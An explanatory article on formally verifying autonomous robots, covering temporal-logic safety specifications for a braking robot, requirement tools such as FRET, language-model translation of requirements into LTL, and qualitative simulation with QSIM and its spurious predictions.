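# Verifying autonomous robots with formal proof and qualitative physics

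## What a proof about a robot does and does not say

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a model of a system meets a written requirement. It has succeeded in industry with software and digital circuits. Machines that move through the physical world are harder to verify, and the case for attempting a proof is strongest when they are autonomous. Michael Fisher, a computer scientist who works on verifying such machines, defines autonomy in a 2019 talk, *Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics*, as a system's ability to make its own decisions and act on them without direct human intervention. Denman (2017) points out in *Automated verification of continuous and hybrid dynamical systems* that airliners fly without a formal safety proof of their dynamics because a pilot supervises the controls and can step in when something fails. Without a pilot, safety depends much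 more on testing.

Qualitative physics is a branch of artificial intelligence that describes the physical world using signs, orderings and directions of change instead of exact numbers. It is useful for verification because a robot has infinitely many possible positions and speeds, while the most automatic proof tools work through finite lists of cases. A qualitative description can group infinitely many exact situations into a few kinds.

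### A robot that brakes

Picture a robot driving straight at a fixed obstacle with its brake on. Let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, and b the constant rate at which the brake takes speed away. While the robot brakes,

d′ = −v and v′ = −b,

where the prime marks a rate of change over time. Distance falls at rate v and speed falls at rate b until the robot stops, and from then on it stands still. Can it touch the obstacle while it is still moving? In symbols, can d reach zero while v is greater than zero?

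The pair (d, v) is the robot's state because, with b fixed, these two values are enough to work out what happens next. A trajectory is the course of the state over time. The model also has two modes, braking and standing, with a switch between them at v = 0. Without the switch, the second equation would make the speed negative and the robot would roll backwards, which braking can't cause.

A hybrid system changes continuously according to differential equations and also switches between discrete modes. Denman's introductory example is a thermostat that turns the heating off above 30°C and on again below 20°C. The temperature follows a different differential equation in each mode. Most robots are hybrid systems, since their software makes discrete decisions and their bodies follow continuous mechanics.

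Now suppose the brake slows the robot by 2 metres per second every second. In a simulation where the robot starts 1.5 metres from the obstacle at 2 metres per second, it stops after one second with half a metre to spare. If it starts from the same place at 3 metres per second, it hits the obstacle at about 1.7 metres per second. Each run covers only one starting state, and there are infinitely many other combinations of speed and distance. Here we can infer some of the other results because a faster start can only be worse, but we can't rely on that for a robot with several modes and nonlinear forces. Rounding errors also build up during a simulation, so for nonlinear systems Denman considers the computed trajectories generally valid only over short intervals of time.

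Testing is still a good way to find faults. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2020) cites a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues of 33 bugs that occurred during a robot's field test. They could reproduce all but one in a low-fidelity simulation. That rate is impressive, but it covers only bugs that had already been seen, so it does not show how many bugs both the field test and the simulation missed.

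In the notation of *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2021), a proof shows that a model M satisfies a property P. The paper's example is a program whose parts use locks to take turns. A proof that the program is free of deadlock assures every user that it will never reach a deadlocked state. For the robot, M is the pair of equations with the switch, and P is the requirement that d never reaches zero while v is above zero. P is a universal property, meaning a requirement about all possible behaviours, so a proof of it has to name a set of starting states and cover every trajectory from each of them, including those that nobody simulated.

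### Erring on the safe side

Denman reports the well-known theoretical result that no general algorithm can decide, for every hybrid system, whether it can reach an unsafe state. Since no method can always give an answer, the next best thing is soundness, which means that whatever a method proves is true of the model. A sound method may still run forever, or give up on a robot that is in fact safe.

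Engineers usually analyse a difficult model by replacing it with a simpler one. For a safety proof to carry over to the original, the simpler model must be an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every behaviour of the original and possibly some that the original lacks. Suppose an engineer does not trust the figure of 2 for the brake and assumes only that it delivers between 1 and 3. The new model contains the original robot's behaviour and many others. If none of these behaviours ends in a moving collision, the original robot is safe.

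A collision in the wider model does not prove that the original robot will crash. The wider model includes a weak brake of 1, and a robot with that brake, starting 1.5 metres from the obstacle at 2 metres per second, hits it at 1 metre per second. The robot with a brake of exactly 2 stops in time, as the first simulation showed. For that robot the collision is a spurious behaviour, one that the simplified model predicts but the original system cannot show. So a warning from an over-approximation needs a closer look, although an all-clear still holds for the original system. An approximation that left out some real behaviours could give a false all-clear, because the missing ones might be the crashes.

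### Model checking and theorem proving

Model checking is an exhaustive search. A program starts from the initial states of a finite model, follows every possible step to every state it can reach, and checks whether the requirement holds. If some path breaks the requirement, the program can usually return that path for an engineer to examine. The method is attractive mainly because the search needs no human guidance. But the number of states grows quickly with the size of the model. Twenty on/off switches have about a million combinations and forty have about a trillion, so the computer can run out of memory before the search finishes. This problem is called the state space explosion. The braking robot has a more basic problem, because d and v range over the real numbers and even this tiny model has infinitely many states. Somebody has to convert it into a finite model before an ordinary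 model checker can search it, and that conversion has to be sound.

Theorem proving derives results from axioms by fixed rules, so a few lines of algebra can cover infinitely many states at once. Fisher describes it as writing the system's behaviour as a logical formula A and then proving that A implies the requirement R. With interactive provers such as Isabelle or PVS, a person constructs the proof, which takes a great deal of skill, and the software helps and checks it. Automated provers find the proof themselves but handle a narrower range of statements. In work finished in 2014, Denman found that automated provers tend to struggle beyond four or five continuous variables, while real systems can have tens or hundreds.

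The two styles can also be combined. Denman connected PVS to MetiTarski, an automated prover for inequalities that involve functions such as sines and exponentials. One lemma needed 171 calls to MetiTarski, and the whole proof ran in 37 seconds. The trade-off for this speed was that PVS accepted MetiTarski's answers without rebuilding the steps, so the lemma is only as reliable as MetiTarski and the arithmetic programs underneath it. This matters much less than whether the model is right, but it is still one of the proof's assumptions.

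### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which means checking whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which means checking whether the specification and the model behind it fit the world and the system's purpose. Luckcuck quotes the software engineer Barry Boehm's informal version, in which verification answers "Am I building the product right?" and validation answers "Am I building the right product?"

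The University of Liverpool's *Verification & Validation* page describes formal verification as exhaustive analysis and mathematical proof that a system will always meet its formal requirements. For a robot, this is slightly overstated, because the proof is about a model and applies to the robot only as far as the model fits it. Denman writes that the finished system can still fail, because nothing guarantees that the specification is correct, and manufacturing faults or human error can undo a correct design. He adds that simulation would not catch these problems either, which is fair, since a simulator runs on the same kind of model.

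The braking robot could fail in several such ways. On a wet floor, b may be half of what the model assumes. The sensor may report d a fifth of a second late. The obstacle may be a person walking towards the robot, in which case d falls at a rate greater than v and the first equation is wrong. Luckcuck uses the term "reality gap" for the difference between design-time models of the environment and the real world, and he considers the operating environment arguably the biggest challenge from outside the system. The requirement can also be wrong. "Never touch the obstacle while moving" permits the robot to stop a millimetre from somebody's foot. Even a flawless proof would leave all these problems in place, because they come from the choice of M or P, which is made before the proof starts.

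Physical testing appears under both headings in Fisher's talk. A single run down a corridor can check the robot against its specification and also reveal that the specification omits wet floors. A mathematical proof cannot reveal such an omission, so even people who have a proof go on testing.

### Where qualitative physics came from

Qualitative physics began with the observation that people reach sound conclusions about the physical world from very little information. For example, anyone knows that water heated in a sealed container can boil, and that the container may burst if the heating continues, without knowing the boiling point or the strength of the metal. In 1978 Patrick Hayes proposed writing down all of this everyday knowledge in formal symbols. Johan de Kleer and John Seely Brown worked on devices made of connected parts, and *A Framework For A Qualitative Physics* (1984) opens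 with their questions about what change is, what causes it and how to describe it. Kenneth Forbus built his theory of the same period around processes such as heating and flowing, describing when they occur, what they affect and when they stop. In *A view on qualitative physics* (1993), de Kleer counted his main paper with Brown among the first in what had become a large and active area.

Denman illustrates the idea with a bathtub. If water flows in faster than it flows out, the tub will eventually overflow, and one can conclude this without knowing the tub's size, the present water level or either flow rate. The example is good partly because it shows that reasoning without numbers still rests on assumptions, which are easy to miss in a familiar story. The inflow has to stay greater than the outflow, by a margin that does not shrink toward zero. A real drain runs faster as the water gets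 deeper, so a tub that starts out filling may settle at a level below the rim.

De Kleer and Brown's program, ENVISION, recorded each quantity only as negative, zero or positive. It described a resistor only by the rule that voltage and current have the same sign. When a positive quantity is added to a negative one, signs alone don't determine the sign of the sum, so the program had to consider all three possibilities. Benjamin Kuipers used a richer description that gives each quantity its own landmarks, values at which something of interest changes, such as a full tank or zero speed. His method, described in *Qualitative Simulation* (Kuipers, 2001), derives the possible behaviours from a model even when the exact equations are unknown.

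Qualitative physics is more than a theory of common sense because it comes with a guarantee. Kuipers shows that his method predicts every real behaviour consistent with the incomplete model, though he concedes that some of its predictions may be spurious. The predictions are therefore an over-approximation, which errs on the safe side. For the braking robot, the same description, "distance falls while speed is positive" and "speed falls while the brake is on", is true whether b is 2 or 0.2, and even if b varies, as long as it stays positive.

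### Reliability and beneficiality

A proof about d and v provides only part of what a person needs to know to decide whether to trust a robot in a hospital ward. Fisher calls trust complex and subjective, and divides trustworthiness into at least two aspects: whether the robot works reliably and predictably (reliability), and whether it is trying to help us and not to harm us (beneficiality).

*Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability* (Mousavi, Cavalcanti, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) uses the killer robot from the film *The Terminator* to show that a reliable system can still be harmful. Given what that robot intends, its victims would much prefer it to be unreliable. The paper also mentions a real example, systems that covertly pollute more than the law allows, which may work exactly as their makers planned.

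Other lists are longer, such as the one in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (2022), which has seven factors, including security against attack, explainability and regulation. Wing separates reliability (doing the right thing) from safety (doing no harm). A proof that the braking robot never hits anything while moving would count as safety in her scheme and reliability in Fisher's. Under either label, a physical safety proof is evidence about what the robot's body will do under stated conditions, but not about why the robot was heading down that corridor.

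Fisher thinks formal verification can also help with the second aspect, perhaps even more. An engineer can in principle inspect a robot's program to find out what options it had and why it chose one of them, which nobody can do with a human pilot. This works only if the robot's high-level decisions are made in a separate component that holds explicit reasons. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher said that he wanted to keep this component as small as possible, because verification takes a lot of resources and is unlikely to be feasible for very large agents. He hoped to prove, for example, that when someone asks the robot a question, the probability is at least 80% that within 30 seconds it believes the request has been made and intends to reply. At the time, logics that combine probability, time, belief and intention had received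 little detailed study.

Even a proof like that would depend on a specification, and somebody would have to write down what counts as helping. The braking model is narrower and begins only when the brake goes on. Whether the software applies the brake in time is a separate question with its own methods.

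## State the bounds and the assumptions they rest on

"The robot must not hurt anyone" is a sensible wish, but no program can check it, because nothing in the model stands for hurt. Engineers make the wish checkable by working from hazards, the specific ways in which harm could come about. One hazard of the braking robot is that it runs into the obstacle. The matching requirement, never to touch the obstacle while moving, becomes in the model's variables

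always (d = 0 → v = 0),

where the arrow means "implies".

The formula contains only distance, d, and speed, v, so it covers a collision whatever the cause. *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* (Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues, 2021) lists causes including a failed sensor, software that misreads the surroundings and worn tyres that slip. The formula is still satisfied if the robot stops with somebody's leg pinned against the wall, because d and v are then both zero.

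Finding the hazards takes a systematic search. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) worked with requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed, some of which came from asking what would happen if the robot left out an action, did it unprompted, did it early or late, or did it with a wrong value. Asking about unprompted actions reveals a hazard that the braking formula misses, since somebody may be walking close behind a robot that brakes for no reason.

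The dressing project turned 146 requirements into 117 distinct formal ones. Different hazards often led to the same required behaviour, while some requirements contained several behaviours and had to be split. A domain expert chose numbers to replace vague words, drawing on experience with laboratory dressing trials. "Timely" became 30 seconds in one requirement and five time steps in another, and "a high level of accuracy" in detecting possible collisions became a probability of at least 0.9. These numbers are now precise enough to question, and someone should question them, because a detector that misses one possible collision in ten meets the requirement.

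### Always, eventually and until

The word "always" in the formula is an operator of linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for how facts change along a sequence of states. *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (2025) cites several surveys that found LTL to be the predominant logic for robot requirements. LTL formulas are built from atomic propositions such as "d = 0", which are true or false in each state. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) explains that a labelling function lists, for each state, the propositions that hold in it. The function converts a trajectory into a sequence of these lists, and the formula is true or false of that sequence.

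| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| always p | p holds now and at every later step | always (d = 0 → v = 0) |
| eventually p | p holds now or at some later step | eventually (v = 0) |
| p until q | q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before it | brake on until v = 0 |

"Until" is stricter here than in everyday English, because it requires q to happen. A variant called weak until also allows p to go on forever without q.

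One starting state can lead to many trajectories if the model leaves something open, such as a brake strength anywhere between 1 and 3. An LTL formula describes a single trajectory, and a verifier normally checks it on all of them. Computation tree logic (CTL) instead includes path quantifiers in the formula, which specify whether a property must hold "on all paths" or "on some path". For the robot that starts 1.5 metres away at 2 metres per second, "on all paths, always (d = 0 → v = 0)" is false, because a brake of 1 ends in a collision. "On some path, eventually (v = 0 and d > 0)" is true, because a brake of 2 stops the robot in time. A designer can use the second formula to check whether stopping is possible at all, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will stop.

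### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. The braking formula is a safety property, and a robot that never moves satisfies it because its speed is always zero, which makes the right-hand side of the implication always true. To rule out this robot, the specification also needs a liveness property, such as "eventually the robot reaches the end of the corridor". If the obstacle blocks the whole corridor, no robot can satisfy both properties.

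A log that ends in a collision is enough to refute the safety property, but no finite log can refute the claim that the robot will eventually arrive, because it might still arrive after the log ends. Engineers therefore often prefer a deadline, such as the dressing robot's 30 seconds for corrective action, because a log can show that it was missed.

### Measuring the margin

LTL gives a yes or a no, and it counts steps instead of seconds. Signal temporal logic (STL) works with measured quantities in real time. Its basic statements are inequalities, and its operators can carry time limits. Each formula has a robustness value, which is positive if a run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it. For "d ≥ 0.3" at a single moment, the value is d − 0.3. "Always" takes the smallest value over the period and "eventually" the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" the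 larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

Suppose the robot from the earlier example must stay at least 0.3 metres from the obstacle throughout the first 2 seconds. With a brake of 2, it is 1.5 metres away at the start, 0.75 after half a second, and 0.5 when it stops. The margins at these moments are 1.2, 0.45 and 0.2, so the robustness value of the run is 0.2. With a brake of 1.5, the robot stops about 0.17 metres away and the value is about −0.13.

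A value of 0.2 means that every distance reading in that run could be wrong by just under 0.2 metres without changing the verdict. Since the value describes only one run, it is a tool for ranking tests and finding near misses.

The value also depends on how the requirement is written. The original braking formula is equivalent to "always (d > 0 or v ≤ 0)", whose value at any moment is the larger of d and −v. At contact, d is 0, so a crash at 1.7 metres per second scores 0, the same as a gentle touch. To make the value reflect severity, an engineer has to choose inequalities whose value falls as impact speed rises.

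### What the robot takes for granted

No brake can make the formula true for a robot that starts ten centimetres from a wall at 3 metres per second. The formula needs conditions, and the usual form for them is an assume-guarantee statement: if these things hold, the system guarantees those. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, call this a fundamental pattern that many specifications follow. The braking robot needs a starting condition, that it begins braking far enough away, and at least three environment assumptions, meaning statements about its surroundings on which the proof depends:

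- While the brake is on and the robot is moving, its speed falls by at least 1 metre per second every second. This limits the floor, the slope and the load.
- The sensor reports any obstacle within 5 metres, no more than a fifth of a second late. This limits how early the robot can start braking, and so the speed from which it can stop.
- The obstacle stays where it is, so that d′ = −v. People who walk need a different definition of safety.

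The specification should require the guarantee (d = 0 → v = 0) to hold for as long as the assumptions have held so far. The statement "if the assumptions always hold, then always (d = 0 → v = 0)" is too weak, because it can be true even if the robot crashes while the assumptions still hold. If the robot hits a wall at noon and somebody spills water on the floor at one o'clock, the assumptions did not always hold, so the statement is true despite the crash.

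Assume-guarantee statements can also specify the individual software modules inside a robot. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026) write one for each module in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* and give rules for deriving properties of the whole system from them. In the braking robot, the sensor module might guarantee a distance reading accurate to ten centimetres, which the braking module would then assume. Their tool also turns the statements into runtime monitors, which check them while the robot operates, but the statements themselves still need validation.

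### Structured English and ready-made patterns

FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool developed at NASA's Ames Research Center, lets engineers write requirements in a restricted English called FRETISH and translates them into temporal logic. A FRETISH sentence has fields for scope, condition, component, the word "shall", timing and response, and newer versions add one for probability. The braking requirement could read "Whenever touching_obstacle Robot shall immediately satisfy stopped".

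A single word in this language can change when a requirement applies. The dressing robot has the requirement "Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped". The LTL that FRET generates for it applies only at the step where tracking is lost, so a robot that started moving again one step later, without regaining tracking, would satisfy it. Replacing "Upon" with "Whenever" would close this gap. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes the simulator and diagrams that FRET provides to help users notice such subtleties. *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), which is about an aircraft engine controller, reports that the industrial partner valued FRET mainly for making people think about what their requirements meant.

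Specification patterns are templates for recurring requirements. Each pattern in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019) consists of a template formula in LTL or CTL, with notes on its intended use, known uses and relation to other patterns. The notes are as valuable as the formula. For example, "visit A, then B" might become "eventually (A and eventually B)", which allows the robot to pass through B on its way to A. If B is a clean room and the robot gets washed at A, the engineer also needs "not B until A".

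### Letting a language model write the formula

Language models can now translate free English into LTL, but their error rates depend heavily on the task. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, tested GPT-4o on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. It identified 98.5% of the atomic propositions but produced only 49 correct formulas. Their own method did much better. In it, the model breaks each requirement into a tree, and fixed rules then build the formula. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, ran six models five times each on 15 software requirements and judged the 450 formulas by hand. Schön and colleagues ran two of the strongest current models once each on three sets of commands and used a program to check whether each formula was equivalent to a reference.

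| Study | Task | Translator | Wrong formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Aerospace requirements | GPT-4o alone | 56% |
| Ma and colleagues | Aerospace requirements | Model plus fixed rules | 12% |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | Software requirements | Six models, first attempt | 17–37% |
| Schön and colleagues | Mine rover commands | Claude Opus 5.5 / GPT-6 Astra | 3% / 4% |
| Schön and colleagues | Commands with new place and object names | Claude Opus 5.5 / GPT-6 Astra | 9% / 12% |
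| Schön and colleagues | Sentences with nested conditions | Claude Opus 5.5 / GPT-6 Astra | 26% / 27% |

The tasks differ too much for the table to show progress over time. The rover commands combine a few known patterns, but Opus 5.5 still got about 17 of 599 wrong. That error rate may be acceptable if a person reads each formula before the rover moves, but not if the formula is the only statement of what counts as safe.

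A formula can have valid syntax and still be wrong. Schön and colleagues also built a small translator that answers multiple-choice questions about a command and assembles the formula from the answers. It runs on a Raspberry Pi, and all its formulas are well-formed, but 5% of its rover formulas were wrong. Ma and colleagues call such errors "silent failures". In one of their examples, GPT-4o mistranslated "unless" as a simple negation where the reference formula has "until". Even that reference is debatable, because "until" in its standard definition, unlike "unless", requires the exception to happen eventually.

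Asking for several formulas raises the chance that one is right, but someone then has to recognise it. *ClarifySTL* (2026) instead presents an interactive translator for STL that settles the meaning with the user first.

### How a specification goes wrong

An implication holds whenever its left-hand side is false, so a check can pass without testing the behaviour that matters. For example, the braking robot starts 1.5 metres from the obstacle at 3 metres per second, in a crude simulator that records its state ten times a second and lets it pass through the obstacle. In one sample the robot is 6 centimetres in front of the obstacle, and in the next it is 11 centimetres beyond it. The distance d is never exactly 0 in any sample, so "always (d = 0 → v = 0)" passes. Replacing d = 0 with d ≤ 0 makes the check catch the crash.

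Newcomb and Ochoa found a related mistake in their hardest requirement, which allowed manual override except under two conditions. One model wrote, in effect, "always, if neither condition holds, override is permitted next". When one of the conditions does hold, the "if" clause is false, so the formula imposes no constraint and fails to forbid the override. Only 17% of first attempts at this requirement were correct.

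The only visible sign of this fault is a successful check, so an engineer has to look for it. The engineer can add a deliberate error to the model and see whether the check still passes, or test whether the left-hand side becomes true on some path.

Requirements can also contradict one another or omit the starting conditions they need. FRET can look for these faults by checking realisability, which is whether any implementation could satisfy the whole set. Chakraborty and colleagues found that one requirement made the dressing robot confirm a command as soon as it was ambiguous or risky, while two others made it use more than one mode of communication before confirming. They proposed a correction but did not report whether it removed the conflict. In four of their six categories of requirements, the checker also found problems that they traced to missing assumptions about the initial state.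 These faults are the easiest to catch because the tool reports them before anyone builds anything, although some checks timed out.

Other faults come from propositions that no sensor measures exactly. The formula "Always (person present → robot stopped)" depends on whether a person is present, but the software has only its detector's reports. If an engineer replaces "person present" with "person detected", the robot can hit someone it failed to detect and still satisfy the formula. The robot's own log will show no violation, so the fault appears only when somebody compares the log with an independent record, such as a video. Fisher and colleagues describe a robot that handed objects to people. Trials with users revealed that some of its sensors were giving false negatives, and the team used these findings to refine the formal model and the simulator. The dressing robot's collision requirement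 handles this problem better because it lists the possible collision and its detection separately and states how often the two must agree.

A hazard missing from the specification violates no formula, so engineers discover it through a physical trial, a near miss or an accident. Farrell and colleagues describe 20 requirements for a robotic arm that grasps space debris. Some seemed satisfied in simulation until tests on a physical testbed exposed the limits of the hardware. Fisher and colleagues do not expect anyone to anticipate every hazard in a complex mission, so they argue that verification must examine how well the robot recognises a dangerous situation and whether it responds for the right reasons.

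## Build a qualitative model and derive its possible behaviours

A qualitative model of the braking robot takes only a few lines. The modeller lists the quantities, gives each one its landmarks, and writes down how the quantities constrain one another. For this robot the quantities are the distance d, the speed v and the acceleration a. Zero is a landmark for all three. The starting distance d₀, the starting speed v₀ and the braking value −b are landmarks too, although nobody has to supply numbers for them. Three constraints connect the quantities:

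- d changes at the rate −v.
- v changes at the rate a.
- a stays at −b, which is below zero.

The modeller also states where the model stops applying. When v reaches zero, the robot switches to standing, and when d reaches zero, the obstacle blocks the robot's path.

A landmark should mark a change in what can happen. Forbus (1984) illustrates this in *Qualitative Process Theory* with a pan of water on a stove. Widening the estimate of the water's temperature from 70–80°F to 70–85°F doesn't change the description, because the water is still just warming up. Widening it to 70–220°F does, because the water may now be boiling. For the robot, a distance of 5 metres should be a landmark if the sensor's range ends there, but 4 metres probably shouldn't.

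Leaving something out is also a modelling decision. Kuipers points out that anyone who builds a model assumes it includes every object and relationship that matters for its purpose. Forbus suggests deciding what to include by the rule that things can interact only when they touch in some way. Someone building a clock in the basement can therefore ignore the furnace in the corner, unless its thermostat sticks and it explodes.

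Contradictory constraints are more dangerous than missing ones. No system can satisfy them, so a simulation may return no behaviours, and the robot would then appear safe only because there were no behaviours to check for collisions. To rule out a contradiction, Kuipers recommends giving one exact differential equation that fits the model. For the robot, d′ = −v and v′ = −2 are enough.

### Adding and multiplying signs

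The simplest qualitative arithmetic works with signs alone. In these tables a question mark means that the result can have any sign.

| Sum | − | 0 | + |
|---|---|---|---|
| **−** | − | − | ? |
| **0** | − | 0 | + |
| **+** | ? | + | + |

| Product | − | 0 | + |
|---|---|---|---|
| **−** | + | 0 | − |
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **+** | − | 0 | + |

The product table has no question marks, but the direction in which a product changes over time can still be ambiguous. The rate of change of f × g is the sum f′g + fg′. For example, the heat that a brake produces each second is its force times the robot's speed. If the force rises while the speed falls, one term is positive and the other is negative, so the heating may rise, fall or hold steady.

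Landmarks recover some of the lost information. Suppose that A + B = C, that all three are positive, and that B and C are both falling towards zero. B must get there first, because C is larger than B by the amount A. Kuipers generalised this kind of argument. If the values p, q and r once satisfied p + q = r, then at any other moment

(f − p) + (g − q) = (h − r),

and the signs of the three brackets have to agree with the addition table. When f, g and h are all falling towards p, q and r, each may or may not arrive at the next moment, which makes eight combinations. The equation eliminates four of them.

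### Components, processes and constraints

De Kleer and Brown, Forbus, and Kuipers all use constraints of this sort, but start from different descriptions of the physical system.

| | What the modeller writes | For the braking robot | What "Y rises with X" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Kleer and Brown | Components, their connections, and a rule for each type of component | Brake, wheels and floor | X and Y always change in the same direction |
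| Forbus | Processes, with their conditions and effects | Moving, braking, colliding | Y rises with X if everything else stays equal |
| Kuipers | Variables, landmarks and constraints | d, v, a and the three constraints above | Y is a fixed increasing function of X |

De Kleer and Brown require a component's rule to hold in any device that contains it. The rule for a brake can state that the brake's force opposes the robot's motion, but not that the brake stops the robot before the obstacle, because that would assume the behaviour the model is meant to derive.

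This approach suited electronics, where an engineer can usually match each real part to one standard component. Forbus found it unnatural for steam plants, because explaining them involves physical processes that cross component boundaries. Forbus (1988) adds that a simple metal plate can act as a spring, a mass or a damper, depending on its properties and what it is attached to. Traditional system dynamics leaves that choice to the engineer's intuition, and he wanted qualitative physics to account for it. In his own theory, the program determines which processes are active before it assembles the constraints.

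Kuipers takes the constraints as given. An engineer who has an exact equation can translate it term by term. If air resistance adds to the braking, so that v′ = −b − cv², the right-hand side becomes "a falls as v rises". The qualitative version covers every law in which air resistance grows with speed. Any solution of the exact equation satisfies the constraints, but a behaviour that satisfies the constraints may not solve the exact equation.

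His definition of "rises with" is also the strictest of the three, and his proof that the simulation misses no real behaviour depends on it. A modeller who writes "braking force rises with pedal pressure" is therefore claiming that the same pressure always gives the same force. A brake that weakens as it heats up violates that constraint, so the model would need temperature as another variable.

### One step of QSIM

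Kuipers's algorithm, QSIM, gives each quantity a magnitude and a direction of change. The magnitude is either a landmark value or the gap between two neighbouring landmarks, and the direction is rising, steady or falling. This description changes only at particular moments, so a behaviour alternates between those moments and the intervals between them.

The braking robot starts with d at d₀ and v at v₀, both falling. Immediately afterwards, both are between zero and their starting values and still falling. QSIM finds what can end this interval by listing every change that continuity permits and deleting those that break a constraint.

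1. **List the changes for each quantity.** A quantity falling between two landmarks has four options. It can reach the lower landmark while still falling, become steady exactly at that landmark, become steady at a new value before it, or continue as it was. Both d and v have these four options and a has only one, which makes 16 combinations.
2. **Apply each constraint separately.** Because a is negative, v has to be falling, and this leaves two of its four options. Because d changes at the rate −v, it must be steady if v is zero and falling if v is positive. This leaves 8 of the 16 pairs of options for d and v.
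3. **Compare constraints that share a quantity.** Both constraints involve v, so QSIM deletes every pair in which v takes an option that the other constraint has excluded. Four pairs remain.
4. **Assemble complete states and discard repetitions.** In one of the four, both quantities continue as they were, so nothing has changed. Three new states remain.

| Outcome | Distance d | Speed v |
|---|---|---|
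| The robot stops short | Steady at a new landmark between 0 and d₀ | 0 |
| It touches at zero speed | Steady at 0 | 0 |
| It hits while moving | 0 and falling | Positive and falling |

The new landmark in the first row is a name for the place where the robot stops. Its only other property in the model is that it lies somewhere between the obstacle and the starting point.

### Why signs cannot choose between the outcomes

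All three outcomes can happen. With braking of 2 metres per second squared and a starting speed of 2 metres per second, the robot needs v₀²/2b = 1 metre to stop. If it starts 1.5 metres from the obstacle, it stops short. From exactly 1 metre it reaches the obstacle at zero speed, and from half a metre it hits at about 1.4 metres per second. These three cases have the same qualitative model and the same qualitative starting state, so any method that dropped an outcome would be wrong about one of them.

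A better algorithm cannot change this, because the outcome depends on whether d₀ is greater than v₀²/2b, and knowing that d₀, v₀ and b are all positive is not enough to determine that. Somebody has to either state which is greater or provide numbers from which it can be calculated.

The three branches also don't show how likely each outcome is. Touching at zero speed is listed in the same way as the other two, even though it requires d₀ to equal v₀²/2b exactly, which will almost never happen.

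If the brake can vary, the robot may never stop. For example, if the brake weakens in proportion to the speed, so that v′ = −v, the speed approaches zero but never reaches it in finite time. QSIM can represent this behaviour because it treats infinity as a landmark for time, and the speed reaches zero there.

### The spring and its false branches

A mass on a frictionless spring also produces three branches, but two of them are impossible. Let x be the mass's displacement from the centre, v its velocity and a its acceleration. The constraints are that x changes at rate v, v changes at rate a, and a falls as x rises, with both zero at the same time. The last constraint holds for any spring whose restoring force grows as it is stretched or squeezed, whatever the exact law.

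The mass starts at the centre, moving in the positive direction at speed V. Kuipers reports a simulation that passes through eight states without branching:

| Time | x | v | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| t₀ | 0, rising | V, steady | 0, falling |
| t₀ to t₁ | Positive, rising | Positive, falling | Negative, falling |
| t₁ | Maximum, steady | 0, falling | Minimum, steady |
| t₁ to t₂ | Positive, falling | Negative, falling | Negative, rising |
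| t₂ | 0, falling | Minimum, steady | 0, rising |
| t₂ to t₃ | Negative, falling | Negative, rising | Positive, rising |
| t₃ | Minimum, steady | 0, rising | Maximum, steady |
| t₃ to t₄ | Negative, rising | Positive, rising | Positive, falling |

QSIM adds the maxima and minima as new landmarks as it runs. At the end of the table, the mass is returning to the centre and its velocity is climbing back towards V. QSIM keeps three possibilities for what happens next. If the velocity reaches V exactly when the mass reaches the centre, the state is the same as at t₀ and the cycle repeats. If the mass reaches the centre first, the velocity peaks below V and the swing has shrunk. If the velocity reaches V first, it goes on to a higher peak and the swing has grown.

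Only the repeating cycle is possible, because energy is conserved. The acceleration is a = −f(x), where f is some increasing function. Per unit mass, the kinetic energy is v²/2 and the energy stored in the spring is the area under f between 0 and x. Their total changes at the rate va + f(x)v, which is always zero. The stored energy is zero at the centre, so the mass must pass the centre at the same speed every time.

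QSIM misses this because it derives each state from the qualitative description of the one before. In a numerical simulation, the exact values of x and v preserve the energy from one step to the next, apart from rounding errors, but the description "x is negative and v is between 0 and V" fits states with many different energies. The same choice comes up again at later landmarks, so the predictions include a spring whose swing shrinks, grows and then shrinks again.

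A program that records only signs never branches here, because it can't represent whether the swings are growing, shrinking or staying equal. Kuipers points to a description by de Kleer and Daniel Bobrow of a spring with friction, which came out as a repeating cycle even though friction makes the real oscillation die away.

The two false branches are called spurious behaviours, and they can raise false alarms. If the mass were the tip of a flexible robot arm, with a shelf just beyond its furthest swing, the branch where the swing grows would predict a collision that no spring of this type could cause.

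### No simulator is both sound and complete

In 1984 de Kleer and Brown conjectured that simulators of this sort predict only genuine behaviours. The spring example disproved this for the programs of the time, but it was still possible that enough extra filters would remove every false prediction. A. C. Cem Say and H. Levent Akın proved in 2003 that they can't. They showed that no program that uses QSIM's full language for models and predictions can be both sound and complete. Sound here means that the program predicts every real behaviour, and complete means that every behaviour it predicts belongs to at least one exact system that fits the model.

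*Causes of Ineradicable Spurious Predictions in Qualitative Simulation* (Yılmaz and Say, 2006) outlines the proof. It rests on Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to find a procedure that decides whether any given polynomial equation, such as x² − 2y² = 1, has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have proved that no such procedure exists. Say and Akın showed how to turn each equation into a qualitative model that is inconsistent exactly when the equation has no solution. A sound and complete simulator would return a behaviour when the equation has a solution and report an inconsistency when it doesn't. It could therefore decide whether any such equation has a solution, which is impossible.

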